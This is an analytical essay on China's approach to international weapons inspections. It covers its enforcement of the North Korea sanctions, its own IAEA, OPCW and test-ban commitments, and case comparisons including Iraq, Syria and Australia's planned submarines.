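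The evidence on coal is harder to dismiss. The Panel published a photograph of several North Korean ships loaded with coal and anchored near Lianyungang, a major port on China's east coast. It reported that North Korea was transferring coal between ships there and that its coal exports had risen in 2019 despite the ban. One government told the Panel that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tonnes in the first eight months of that year, most of it transferred to Chinese barges. China could reasonably question that estimate, but its coastguard and harbour officials could hardly have missed the ships near Lianyungang.

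The Panel's last report, published in March 2024, suggests that the oil limits had largely failed. North Korean tankers made 87 deliveries to the country's ports in the first nine months of 2023, according to *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), an analysis on 38 North, a website about North Korea. The country probably imported two or three times its annual allowance of refined fuel, and exceeded the limit for the sixth year running. The totals are uncertain because outsiders have to estimate how full each tanker was.

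China also helped prevent the Council from acting on these estimates. Under Resolution 2397, suppliers report their refined fuel sales every 30 days, and once the reported total reaches 95 per cent of the limit, everyone must stop selling for the rest of the year. Smuggled fuel does not appear in those reports. The sanctions committee could have decided to count it, but the committee works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. 38 North reports that 55 governments called for action over the breach and that Russia and China blocked it. If the committee had agreed, China would also have had to halt its own legal sales.

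The record on workers is less clear. The deadline for sending North Korean workers home passed in December 2019, yet the Panel's last report cited one government's estimate that more than 100,000 were still working in some 40 countries. China is widely thought to have been one of the main hosts. Part of the delay was beyond China's control, because North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 to keep out Covid-19 and did not let most of its citizens abroad return until August 2023.

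American officials regard the failures as deliberate. Lloyd's List, a shipping journal, reports that the US diplomat Dorothy Shea accused China of "looking the other way" while Chinese companies imported North Korean coal and iron ore. It also reports that China's recorded imports from North Korea rose by 19.1 per cent in 2024, but this is weak evidence of violations, since some trade is still legal. The evidence overall suggests that China enforced the rules best in its official trade, where its own statistics would have exposed a breach, and tolerated a good deal of smuggling offshore. Corrupt or overstretched local officials could explain some of the smuggling, but they probably don't explain why it continued for so many years.

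### The vetoes and the end of the Panel

China began to argue for lighter sanctions before it blocked new ones. In December 2019, China and Russia circulated a draft resolution that would have lifted the bans on North Korean seafood and textiles and let the country's workers stay abroad. North Korea had not tested a nuclear weapon or an intercontinental missile for two years, and the two governments thought North Korea should get something in return. They never put the draft to a vote.

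North Korea resumed its long-range missile tests in early 2022. China had already agreed, in Resolution 2397, that the Council would "take action to restrict further" North Korea's petroleum supply after any such launch. In May 2022 the United States proposed cutting the limit on crude to 3 million barrels and the limit on refined products to 375,000. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Russia vetoed the draft. It was the Council's first split over North Korean sanctions since it began imposing them in 2006.

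China argued that more sanctions would only raise tensions, and that the United States had failed to reward North Korea's earlier restraint. It may have been right that more sanctions would not work, since the existing limits were holding so badly. But China had known in 2017 that sanctions might fail, and had still voted for the promise to tighten them. It began voting against pressure on Iran at a similar time, in 2020. In both cases China stopped supporting penalties as its relations with the United States worsened, even though Iran and North Korea were restricting their nuclear activities less than before.

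Russia then vetoed the renewal of the Panel of Experts on 28 March 2024. China abstained, and the other thirteen members voted to keep the Panel. Russia had its own strong motive, since the Panel was investigating shipments from North Korea that appeared to contain ammunition for the war in Ukraine. But 38 North reports that Russia and China had both tried to make the renewal conditional on ending the sanctions within a year, and Shea said Russia had acted with China's "tacit support". By abstaining, China avoided the blame for closing the Panel and was still rid of a body that had repeatedly embarrassed it. It was less cautious in September 2026, when it joined Russia in vetoing a similar panel for Iran.

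The sanctions remain in force, and China is still required to search every cargo. Eight days before the veto, the chair of the UN Security Council's 1718 Committee (2024), which oversees the sanctions, called them "the most comprehensive UN sanctions measures currently in place". The committee still exists but no longer has independent experts to investigate whether countries comply.

In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to publish reports like those of the UN Panel. China has not joined. The team has no mandate from the Security Council, so when it asks a Chinese port or shipping company for records, it has less authority than the Panel had. China's general position also counts against such groups. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published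 by China's State Council Information Office in November 2025, says the government "rejects attempts to replace the UN platform" in arms control. This objection is weaker because China did not vote to keep the Panel.

### Acceptance or silence?

China used to call openly for denuclearisation. After the vote on Resolution 2270 in 2016, its ambassador, Liu Jieyi, told reporters that China "adheres to achieving denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The 2025 white paper has a paragraph on Korea in its section on nuclear non-proliferation, but that paragraph mentions neither denuclearisation nor inspectors. In it, China calls for peace, stability, prosperity and a political settlement, and urges unnamed parties to give up "aggressive deterrence and coercion". China refers to "the Iranian nuclear issue" in the preceding paragraph, but here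 it treats North Korea's weapons as part of "the Korean Peninsula issue".

China and North Korea have left denuclearisation out of their public accounts of recent meetings between Xi Jinping and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. When the two met in Beijing on 1 December 2026, during Kim's state visit, Xi promised "firm support" for Kim's leadership and called for more trade and new cross-border infrastructure, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Kim* (2026), which does not mention nuclear weapons. North Korean state media did not mention the nuclear programme either, according to Yonhap's *Kim, Xi agree on jointly defending sovereignty, security in Beijing talks* (2026). The two governments had also left out denuclearisation after Kim's visit to Beijing in September 2025 and Xi's to Pyongyang in June 2026.

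One explanation is that China has quietly accepted a nuclear-armed North Korea. CNA's *South Korea says China has not accepted North Korea as nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that analysts and South Korean newspapers have raised this possibility. The white paper is probably their best evidence. Xi could have left the subject out of a summit statement to be polite to a guest, but China didn't have to agree the white paper's wording with anyone. China has also become more generous to North Korea as the arsenal has grown, and no longer publicly makes disarmament a condition of its help.

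The other explanation is that China still wants North Korea to disarm but sees no point in talking about it now. North Korea had moved closer to Russia during the war in Ukraine, and China wanted to regain influence, which public pressure would have made harder. When China signed a statement with Japan and South Korea in May 2024 that merely mentioned denuclearisation, North Korea denounced it the same day. Analysts quoted in *Has Beijing given up on a nuclear weapon-free Korean peninsula?* (Chen, 2026) said China was playing down the issue but had not accepted the arsenal. The same article reports that, after Xi met President Trump in May 2026, the White House announced a "shared goal to denuclearise North Korea". The Chinese statements did not mention this goal. Either China was willing to tell Washington something it would not repeat in public, or the White House overstated what Xi had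 agreed to.

South Korea's government favours this second explanation. A senior official in the president's office said that China was "choosing its words carefully" and had never described North Korea as a nuclear-weapon state, according to *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power* (Yi, 2026). He pointed to a joint declaration against nuclear proliferation that China, the United States and Russia issued in November 2026. But South Korea has its own reasons to hope this is true, and the official admitted that North Korea could take China's silence as consent.

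China's ambassador in Seoul, Dai Bing, said of the nuclear issue on 26 November that the authority of the NPT "must be upheld, and our position remains unchanged". The embassy repeated this answer after the summit, when a reporter asked whether China now accepted North Korea as a nuclear power in practice (Kim, 2026, *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea*). By supporting the treaty, China denies North Korea the formal title of nuclear-weapon state, but that does not mean China will try to disarm it. India and Pakistan cannot have the title either, and China has normal relations with both.

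China's position probably lies between the two explanations, refusing to recognise North Korea's arsenal but doing little to remove it. Its trade may be a better guide to that position than its statements. A South Korean analyst quoted by Associated Press said North Korea badly wants the industrial machinery and parts that Resolution 2397 bans. Another analyst, who visited the border in September 2026, thought Kim was probably disappointed by how little trade had grown since June. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, called cooperation that sanctions restrict "the real test". If China starts openly supplying the banned machinery, it will be much harder to argue that its silence is only tactical.

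## What inspections does China accept on its own territory?

China lets international inspectors into civilian nuclear plants and chemical factories that it has declared, and it reports nuclear exports to the IAEA. It has never let inspectors search China for undeclared nuclear activity or check its nuclear weapons. The NPT lets all five nuclear-weapon states accept less inspection than Iran must, so comparing China with the other four shows what is peculiar to China better than comparing it with Iran.

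### Nuclear plants from a Chinese list

China was the last of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to open any of its nuclear plants to international inspection. In September 1985 its delegate surprised the IAEA's annual conference by offering to place some civilian installations under safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. The resulting voluntary offer agreement took effect in September 1989, more than two years before China joined the NPT.

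Under the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), China gives the agency a list of civilian plants and can add or remove plants when it sees fit. The agency chooses which of the listed plants to inspect. Inspectors check accounts and take measurements there much as they would in Japan, but their purpose is to detect nuclear material that has left the plant without notice. China can take material out by notifying the agency, and safeguards on that material then end. Iran has no such right to move material from a safeguarded plant into a weapons programme.

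China still has duties at the plants the agency has chosen. It can turn down individual inspectors, but if repeated refusals obstruct the work, the Director General takes the matter to the Board of Governors. If the agency can no longer verify the material, the Board can tell China to fix the problem and, if it doesn't, report China to the Security Council, where China has a veto. China can also end the agreement with six months' notice if it concludes, after consulting the agency, that the agreement no longer serves its purpose.

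By April 2026 China had put 30 facilities on its list of those open to International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The IAEA applies safeguards at only two of them. Its records for 2023 list these as an enrichment plant in Shaanxi and the HTR-PM, a gas-cooled reactor in Shandong. In 2023 the agency had 21 facilities under safeguards in Iran and 126 in Japan.

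The IAEA chooses which facilities to inspect, so China is not to blame for the low number. The agency has a limited budget, and it learns little by confirming that a country with nuclear weapons has not diverted fuel from a power station. The figures for the other four are just as small. The table takes its facility counts and access terms from Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) and its dates from IAEA (2020).

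| | Facilities under IAEA safeguards, 2024 | Additional Protocol in force | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | March 2002 | None |
| France | 3 | April 2004 | Limited |
| Russia | 1 | October 2007 | None |
| United Kingdom | 3 | April 2004 | Limited |
| United States | 1 | January 2009 | Similar to the terms for other states |

The larger differences are in what each country offers. The British agreement covers all nuclear material in the country except what is excluded for national security. In France, inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, cover every plant that holds civilian material, and the IAEA also works at La Hague, where France separates plutonium from spent fuel. French authorities reported 10 IAEA visits in 2024, and Britain's regulator counted 37 inspections in its annual report. The IAEA does not publish a figure for China.

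The Chinese foreign ministry's description of its list of 30 facilities mentions several kinds of reactor, an enrichment plant and a fuel production line, but no plant for separating plutonium, although China has built such plants. China also stopped declaring its stock of civilian plutonium to the IAEA after giving the figure for the end of 2016. This gap is more significant than the number of plants under inspection because plutonium can be used to make bombs.

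China has been more helpful with inspection technology. The HTR-PM reactor's fuel consists of hundreds of thousands of balls, each about six centimetres across, which move through the core while it runs, so inspectors cannot simply count fuel rods. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that China and the IAEA jointly worked out a way to safeguard this type of reactor. China also analyses samples for the agency and helps train safeguards staff. China spends money and staff time on this work, but none of it gives inspectors access to anything secret. The work might also make the reactor easier to export.

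### An Additional Protocol without the access

China was the first nuclear-weapon state to bring an Additional Protocol into force, on 28 March 2002, and its diplomats often mention this. Its protocol requires much less than the one Iran applied under the 2015 deal. China agreed to give the IAEA information, mostly about its nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states and its cooperation with them. The protocol does not include complementary access, so inspectors cannot visit sites to check what China reports.

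Export reports are still useful because the IAEA can compare them with what the buyer has declared, so China's protocol mainly burdens China's customers. In 1991 Iran imported almost two tonnes of uranium from China and did not tell the agency, which established the facts only in 2003. If China had been reporting such sales, inspectors would have known to ask Iran about the material twelve years earlier.

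Russia also left out complementary access, but the United States, France and the United Kingdom all accepted some, so China chose the narrow version freely. The contrast with the United States is smaller than it looks in the table, because the US kept the right to protect security-sensitive information, as the US State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) explains. For all five countries, the IAEA draws conclusions only about material in the facilities it has selected, not about whether the rest of their nuclear industry is peaceful.

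China asks non-nuclear-weapon states to accept more inspection than it accepts itself. In *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported making both comprehensive safeguards agreements and the Additional Protocol universal. For a non-nuclear-weapon state, that means accepting the visits that China left out of its own protocol.

China has been most demanding about Australia, which plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. Australia is negotiating the inspection arrangements directly with the IAEA, but China wants all the agency's members to discuss them and decide by consensus. China told the IAEA's 2025 conference that governments must uphold "the highest non-proliferation standards", according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace. The issue is serious, because submarine fuel can be weapons-grade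 and inspectors cannot easily monitor it at sea. But a consensus rule would also give China a veto over a rival's defence project, and China may be pressing for inspection as much because it opposes the submarines as because it worries about the uranium.

### Chemical factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every member, so China cannot choose which factories to offer. It must declare every plant that makes or uses certain chemicals above set quantities. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then decide which to visit. By the end of 2024 they had carried out 701 inspections in China, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. China's State Council Information Office says no other member has received so many.

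The OPCW gives most factories five days' notice of an inspection. Managers brief the inspectors and show them round, and the inspectors compare the equipment and records with what China has declared. They may take samples to check that the plant is not producing nerve agents or other banned substances. They have 24 hours on site unless both sides agree to extend the visit. Plants that handle more dangerous chemicals get 48 hours' notice, and inspectors can stay for up to four days.

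China's total mainly reflects the size of its chemical industry. It has declared more plants than any other member, and the OPCW chooses sites based on those declarations. The convention limits inspections of the most common types of factory to 20 a year in any one country. The 508 visits average about 18 a year since the convention took effect in 1997. They are good evidence that China tolerates regular visits by foreign inspectors to commercial plants, where companies have trade secrets to protect.

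Routine inspections are much weaker evidence about weapons. A government that wanted to make nerve agent would be unlikely to make it in a factory it had declared, and routine inspectors can visit only declared sites. Only a challenge inspection could take them to an undeclared laboratory or a military base. China has accepted the rule that allows challenge inspections but has never had to undergo one.

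The white paper gives no breakdown of the other 193 inspections. Many concern chemical weapons that Japanese forces left in China at the end of the Second World War. Under the convention, Japan must pay for destroying these weapons and supply the experts and equipment, while the OPCW checks the work. China has good reason to welcome inspectors there, because the weapons have, by its count, poisoned more than 2,000 people since 1945, and Japan's destruction plan has missed four deadlines.

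A few of the 193 were more awkward for China because they involved former chemical weapons plants, which it had declared when it joined the convention. Inspectors had to verify that the plants no longer worked. China has thus let foreigners into sites where it once made weapons, although it had already given those weapons up.

China has complained only mildly about the system. *China's Endeavors for Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2005), published by the State Council Information Office, called the convention "a successful example". In it, China asked the OPCW to allocate inspections "in a fair and equitable manner", but did not ask for less access on each visit. China receives more inspections than any other country, so it would probably gain from a different allocation.

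### Nuclear test sites

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would let inspectors into the Lop Nur test site in Xinjiang, one of China's most sensitive military areas. If monitoring stations detected a suspicious event there, inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres. They could fly over the area, measure radioactivity and, with further approval, drill for evidence underground. China could not refuse the inspection, but it could close off sensitive places inside the zone, up to 50 square kilometres in all.

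China fought over two of these rules in the negotiations, which ended in 1996. It wanted inspection requests to rely on the treaty's own network of stations, not on satellite images or other intelligence collected by individual governments. The United States had by far the best intelligence, and China feared that Washington would use it selectively. China proposed giving the international network its own satellites, which suggests that it objected more to individual governments controlling the information than to being monitored. It largely lost this argument, and the final text allows governments to use evidence from their own technical systems if they obtained it in line with international law. When it signed the treaty, China declared that it opposed any use of espionage or human intelligence to infringe its sovereignty.

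The other dispute was over how many members of the treaty's 51-seat executive council must approve an inspection. China wanted two-thirds, or 34, while the draft required a simple majority, or 26. In the summer of 1996 China and the United States settled on 30. Since North America and Western Europe have only ten of the seats, they would need to persuade at least twenty other governments before anyone could inspect Lop Nur.

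Nineteen years later China accepted a similar threshold for Iran. The nuclear deal's Joint Commission required five votes out of eight, or 63 per cent, compared with 59 per cent in the test-ban council, so China did not insist on a proportionally higher barrier for itself. But the two bodies had different members, and in the Joint Commission Western governments already held the five votes needed against Iran.

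None of this has been tried in practice, because the treaty is not in force. China signed it in September 1996 but has not ratified it. The United States has not ratified it either, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. France and the United Kingdom ratified it in 1998. China has therefore accepted inspection of its test site only on paper, and inspections cannot begin until China and several other reluctant governments ratify the treaty.

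The monitoring network already works, but China has been slow to complete its share. It agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory, which together detect underground shocks and low-frequency sound and sample the air for radioactive particles. The treaty's organisation in Vienna certified the first Chinese station only in December 2016, twenty years after China signed. By April 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, six stations were certified and two more, in Xi'an and Shanghai, had started the process. China was still looking for a site for the last one, near Beijing.

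Monitoring stations are fairly easy to accept. Chinese staff run them, the equipment stays in one place, and they can detect a North Korean test as well as a Chinese one. They make it harder for China to hide its own explosions, but stations in neighbouring countries would probably detect all but the smallest anyway.

### Biological laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In the 2025 white paper, China calls for "a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism", and it supports setting up a permanent agency for biological arms control. This is firmer than its position in 2005, when it wanted governments to "explore and formulate concrete measures" through consultation and did not mention verification.

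China's support for a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention has not yet required it to accept any inspections. The United States rejected the last draft in 2001, and governments have not agreed on another. The white paper does not specify whether inspectors could visit undeclared laboratories, how much notice they would give or how many votes an investigation would need. China fought over these details in the test-ban talks. A protocol modelled on the routine chemical inspections would suit China well, because most of the visits would be to declared civilian sites.

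The closest thing to a practical test came in July 2021, when China rejected a World Health Organization plan for further research into the origins of Covid-19 that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. The comparison is imperfect because the organisation had no treaty right to enter and made its request amid American accusations that a laboratory had caused the pandemic. Still, China refused to let outsiders audit even civilian laboratories when the findings might have been damaging.

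The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate alleged attacks with chemical or biological weapons, and China has put forward specialists and laboratories for this work. Most such investigations would take place outside China.

### From civilian industry to military sites

China is most open about civilian industry, where it accepts visits in both the nuclear and chemical fields. It provides information on its exports and lets the IAEA pursue any questions with the buyer. It keeps its own nuclear weapons closed to inspection, applying the rule in the 2025 white paper that each country should decide on nuclear transparency for itself, with measures "implemented by themselves voluntarily in accordance with their national conditions". China adds that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most at present, and offers its promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the best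 example, though inspectors cannot check such a promise.

In its April 2026 report, the foreign ministry argues that the five countries have forces of different sizes and face different threats, and that "inappropriate transparency" could make war more likely. China accepts that checks on nuclear disarmament would be valuable, but wants governments to design them for particular treaties instead of agreeing on a general model. It also refuses to join the United States and Russia in nuclear disarmament talks, saying its force is "nowhere near" as large as theirs.

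In March 2026 China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to see a military nuclear site, the 816 plant in Chongqing. The government had abandoned the plant when it was 85 per cent built, and tourists had been visiting it for years.

The United States and Russia have accepted much more inspection from each other. Under New START, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, each inspected the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases until the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020. The treaty expired in February 2026. Like China, France and the United Kingdom have never accepted comparable inspections of their own warheads and missiles. But all four of these other countries have announced that they no longer produce material for new warheads, while China has made no such public commitment. China supports a treaty that would ban this production under international verification, but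 only if governments negotiate it in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The conference works by consensus, and China itself noted in 2005 that the conference had been unable to do substantive work for years.

China allows foreign inspectors into some of its military sites. In 1997 it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit the forces each country kept within 100 kilometres of their shared borders, and to let the other side's inspectors check. Those inspectors see conventional units but no nuclear weapons, and Chinese officers make the same visits across the border.

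## Does China object to intrusive inspection in principle?

China probably does not object to intrusive inspection in principle, at least in other countries. In 1991 it voted to let UN inspectors go anywhere in Iraq, and today it complains that the IAEA cannot inspect Australia's planned submarines strictly enough. But it keeps its own nuclear weapons sites closed to inspectors, and its willingness to press reluctant governments to accept inspection has varied too much for a single rule to explain.

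### Four explanations

China may object to intrusive inspection anywhere, on grounds of sovereignty. *China's Role in Multilateral Arms Control* (Meier and Staack, 2022) describes a similar official outlook, in which China wants verification to be "as non-intrusive as possible", insists on consensus, and rejects wider powers for international disarmament agencies if these would affect state sovereignty. If this explanation is right, we would expect China to have tried to weaken inspectors' rights even in countries where it had little at stake.

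A second possibility is that China is protecting itself and objects only when it is the country under inspection. If so, it would likely accept deep inspection abroad but restrict it at home.

China may instead care most about consent. It would then accept any depth of inspection that the host country agrees to and a UN or treaty body carries out, and would object only to coercion. China's arms control white papers have consistently rejected "power politics", according to the Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*. If consent is what matters most, China should support negotiated access and oppose demands on unwilling governments, referrals and sanctions.

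The last explanation is that China's position depends on its relations with the inspected country and with Washington. Meier and Staack (2022), in *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control*, argue that China sometimes sees countries with suspect weapons programmes as difficult neighbours and sometimes as useful allies in its competition with the United States. If so, we would expect China to be lenient with its friends and strict with American allies even when their cases are similar, and to cooperate less with the United States as their relations worsen.

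The table compares these predictions with eight cases. "For" means the case supports the explanation, "against" means it is evidence against the explanation, and "neither" means it does not test the explanation.

| Case | What China did | Sovereignty | Self-protection | Consent | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Backed pressure for access until 2012, has opposed it since 2020 | Against | Mixed | Mixed | For |
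| North Korea | Opposed a referral in 1993, backed one in 2003, voted for unlimited access in 2006 | Against | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| China's own sites | Admits inspectors to declared civilian plants but not to nuclear weapons sites | Mixed | For | Neither | Neither |
| Iraq, 1991–2002 | Voted for unrestricted access | Against | For | Against | Mixed |
| Syria's reactor, 2011 | Voted against a referral | For | Against | For | Mixed |
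| Syria's chemical weapons, from 2013 | Voted for unfettered access, later opposed penalties and new investigators | Against | Mixed | For | For |
| Australia's submarines, since 2021 | Wants stricter terms and a say in them | Against | For | Against | For |
| Chemical weapons Japan left in China | Welcomes inspectors | Against | Mixed | For | For |

North Korea is rated "mixed" under relations because it is China's only formal treaty ally. China still supported ten rounds of sanctions against North Korea, so friendship does not determine China's votes.

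### Iraq, where inspectors could go anywhere

China voted for Security Council Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991, just after Iraq lost the Gulf War. As a condition of the ceasefire, Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any material it could use in a nuclear weapon. The IAEA took charge of nuclear inspections. A new UN body, the Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest and could designate sites for inspection beyond those Iraq had declared. Iraq accepted the terms three days after the vote but protested that they were unjust.

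That summer Iraq hid equipment and obstructed the inspectors. In August the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 707, which demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any place, record or vehicle the inspectors wanted to see, and let them fly anywhere over Iraq. In October China voted for Resolution 715, which set up long-term monitoring of Iraqi industry. For two years Iraq refused to accept that monitoring.

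These rights went far beyond what Iran accepted in 2015. Iraq had no 24-day period in which to delay access and no committee in which to contest a request. If China objected in principle to foreign inspectors moving freely through a sovereign country, 1991 was its best opportunity to say so. It could have abstained, as it had the previous November when the Council authorised the war.

China became more reluctant later, when the Council debated punishing Iraq for obstruction. In October 1997 it abstained, along with Russia, France, Egypt and Kenya, on a resolution that threatened to ban obstructive Iraqi officials from travelling abroad. Three weeks later, after Iraq had ordered American inspectors to leave, China voted for the ban. It condemned the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, which began just after the inspectors had left. A year later it abstained on Resolution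 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, that would have the same unrestricted access. Council members disagreed mainly about when sanctions would end.

In November 2002 China voted for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply. The resolution allowed inspectors to enter the presidential palaces without special arrangements and to take Iraqi scientists and their families abroad to interview them in safety. China, France and Russia stated their view that it gave no government an automatic right to attack. Early in 2003, as the United States prepared to invade, China argued for giving the inspectors more time.

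Iraq's consent does not easily explain China's votes. Iraq agreed to Resolution 687 as a defeated country under a trade embargo, and it had not agreed to long-term monitoring when China voted for it. China's relations with Washington do not explain the votes much better. They were poor in 1991, less than two years after the Chinese army had killed protesters in Beijing, so China might have been expected to resist an American plan. It may instead have wanted to repair the relationship, but poor relations could then explain a vote either way, so they do little to explain why China voted in favor.

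A simpler explanation is that China supported inspection to avoid war. This would account for its votes in 1991 and 2002 and its plea for more time in 2003, and it helps explain why China wanted the 2015 deal with Iran. A government with this motive can accept very intrusive inspection, but it will lose interest if it thinks the inspectors' findings are making an attack more likely. China has made roughly that complaint about the IAEA's June 2025 resolution on Iran.

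The Iraq case has a weakness as a precedent because Iraq had invaded and annexed a neighbour, and few governments wanted to defend it. China could vote for intrusive inspection there without conceding much about inspections of other countries.

### Syria's reactor and Syria's chemical weapons

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria let IAEA inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. They found uranium particles that Syria could not convincingly explain, and Syria refused further access to the site and to three other places. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared.

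On 9 June 2011 the Board of Governors voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council. China and Russia voted against. Russia argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. The Council took no action.

The Syria vote is the only case in the table that supports the sovereignty explanation, and it does so only weakly, because the Board was deciding on a referral as well as asking for access. It fits the consent explanation better. Five months later, China voted for a Board resolution pressing Iran about its past weapons work. If China had simply wanted to protect its partners, it would have opposed the Iran resolution and supported the Syria one, because Iran mattered far more to it than Syria did.

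Two differences may account for this. The resolution on Iran made no new referral, and China had helped negotiate it with the other major powers, whereas the United States and its allies had pushed the Syrian one through despite Russian and Chinese opposition. The timing also mattered. In March 2011 China had abstained on a Council resolution authorizing force to protect civilians in Libya. By June NATO was using that resolution to help topple the Libyan government, and European governments were asking the Council to condemn Syria for shooting demonstrators. China had reason to fear that any Council action on Syria might lead to another intervention.

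By contrast, China did not object when the Board reported Libya to the Security Council in March 2004 for its secret nuclear programme. Libya had volunteered the details, invited inspectors in and accepted the referral. The Board acted without a vote and "for information purposes only", and nobody meant the referral as a punishment.

China also cooperated at first over Syria's chemical weapons. In August 2013 a nerve agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened missile strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrender its stockpile. On 27 September the executive council of the OPCW, the convention's inspectorate, gave inspectors the right to visit any site that a member identified as part of Syria's programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. The same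 day, China and the rest of the Security Council endorsed the plan in Resolution 2118, which required Syria to give inspectors unfettered access.

China voted for the resolution. According to Meier and Staack, it also gave money to the joint mission and sent a navy ship, which reached Cyprus in January 2014, to help remove the chemicals. They add that observers saw this as an important signal because China was directly supporting a joint effort by the United States and Russia.

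In August 2015 China also voted to create a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who was carrying out chemical attacks in Syria. The following year the team blamed Syrian government forces for several chlorine attacks. In February 2017 China and Russia vetoed sanctions on those responsible. That autumn Russia blocked the renewal of the team's mandate, while China abstained. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24, with China opposed, to let the organisation itself identify attackers. China has since voted against paying for the new investigators from the regular budget. According to Meier and Staack, China argued that this would give the OPCW investigative powers beyond the intergovernmental sphere.

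The sequence mostly supports the consent explanation. China accepted access to Syrian sites when Syria had agreed to it, though Syria agreed only under the threat of attack. China resisted penalties and officials who could assign blame without governments first agreeing on the verdict. The exception came in 2015, when China voted for a team whose whole purpose was to assign blame. It turned against this kind of investigation only after the findings had gone against Syria. By then, China's relations with Washington and Moscow had also changed, so the consent and relations explanations both fit.

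### Australia's submarines

The AUKUS plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, announced in September 2021, raised a problem for inspectors. The standard safeguards agreement lets a non-nuclear-weapon state take nuclear material out of normal safeguards while using it for a non-explosive military purpose, such as propelling a submarine, if the state first agrees on arrangements with the IAEA. No country had ever used this provision.

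China objected at once. It argued that two nuclear-weapon states would be giving weapons-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons, and that the IAEA had no effective way to verify what became of it. China got the matter onto the Board's agenda, proposed a special committee open to every IAEA member, and demanded that all members agree on the terms by consensus. In September 2022 it submitted a resolution against the plan at the agency's annual conference, but withdrew it after failing to win enough support.

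If China objected only to inspection without consent, it should have had little to complain about in Australia's case. Australia accepts inspection without coercion, is negotiating with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body responsible, and in 1997 became the first country to bring an Additional Protocol into force. China wants the terms to satisfy other governments as well, which amounts to a demand for more inspection than Australia and the agency might agree on. China has taken the opposite position on Iran, urging other governments to leave matters to talks between Iran and the agency.

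Brazil is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine, and in 2022 it began discussing a similar arrangement with the IAEA. China has mounted no comparable campaign against Brazil, a fellow BRICS member. One legitimate reason for the difference is that Brazil plans to make its own fuel, probably of low enrichment, whereas Australia would receive uranium suitable for bombs. But if China's main concern were the gap in the inspection rules, it would worry about both countries, because whichever concludes its arrangement first will set the precedent.

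China's relations with the countries involved probably explain most of its conduct here, though its complaints could still be valid. The case also shows that China is willing to argue for strict inspection when the burden would fall on a rival.

### Japan's abandoned chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a special category for chemical weapons that one state left on another's territory after 1 January 1925 without the other's consent. The category covers the hundreds of thousands of chemical shells and bombs that Japanese forces abandoned in China. The largest known burial site is at Haerbaling in the north-eastern province of Jilin.

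China admits both the Japanese teams that destroy the chemical weapons Japan abandoned there and the OPCW inspectors who check their work. A government that objected to foreign inspectors in principle might have asked Japan for the money and done the work itself. China's acceptance of them counts against the sovereignty explanation, but it is a weaker test of whether China resists inspection to protect its own secrets, because the inspectors are checking Japan's performance and the secrets at stake are Japanese. As the injured party, China also wants an independent record of what Japan has done. Meier and Staack think that Japan's use of chemical and biological weapons in China has had a lasting effect on Chinese attitudes to arms control generally.

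### What is left after the test

Six of the eight cases count against the sovereignty explanation. It fits what China says but is a poor description of how China acts abroad. China may sincerely prefer the least intrusive method that works, but it has repeatedly given up that preference.

Self-protection is a better explanation, but a government that objected only to inspections of itself would have had no reason to oppose the Syrian referral or the recent resolutions on Iran. Concern for the inspected state's consent explains those votes, but not China's positions on Iraq and Australia or its support for sanctions resolutions against Iran and North Korea.

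No case counts clearly against the relations explanation, but this is partly a weakness, because China has so many interests in each country and in Washington that someone who already knows how China voted can nearly always find one that fits. The explanation is more convincing where it predicts a contrast, as it does between Australia and Brazil. Pakistan is another such case. According to Meier and Staack, China sees Pakistan as a counterweight to India, shared information related to nuclear weapons with it, and still supplies it with civilian nuclear technology although Pakistan has never joined the NPT.

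The record suggests that China protects its own military secrets regardless of its relations with other countries, but has no settled objection to intrusive inspection elsewhere. Its attitude to forcing inspectors on an unwilling country depends on who is asking, who is refusing and what might follow. China seems to value consent, but cites it more often when the country refusing inspectors is a partner.

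### Why a weaker country might fear inspectors

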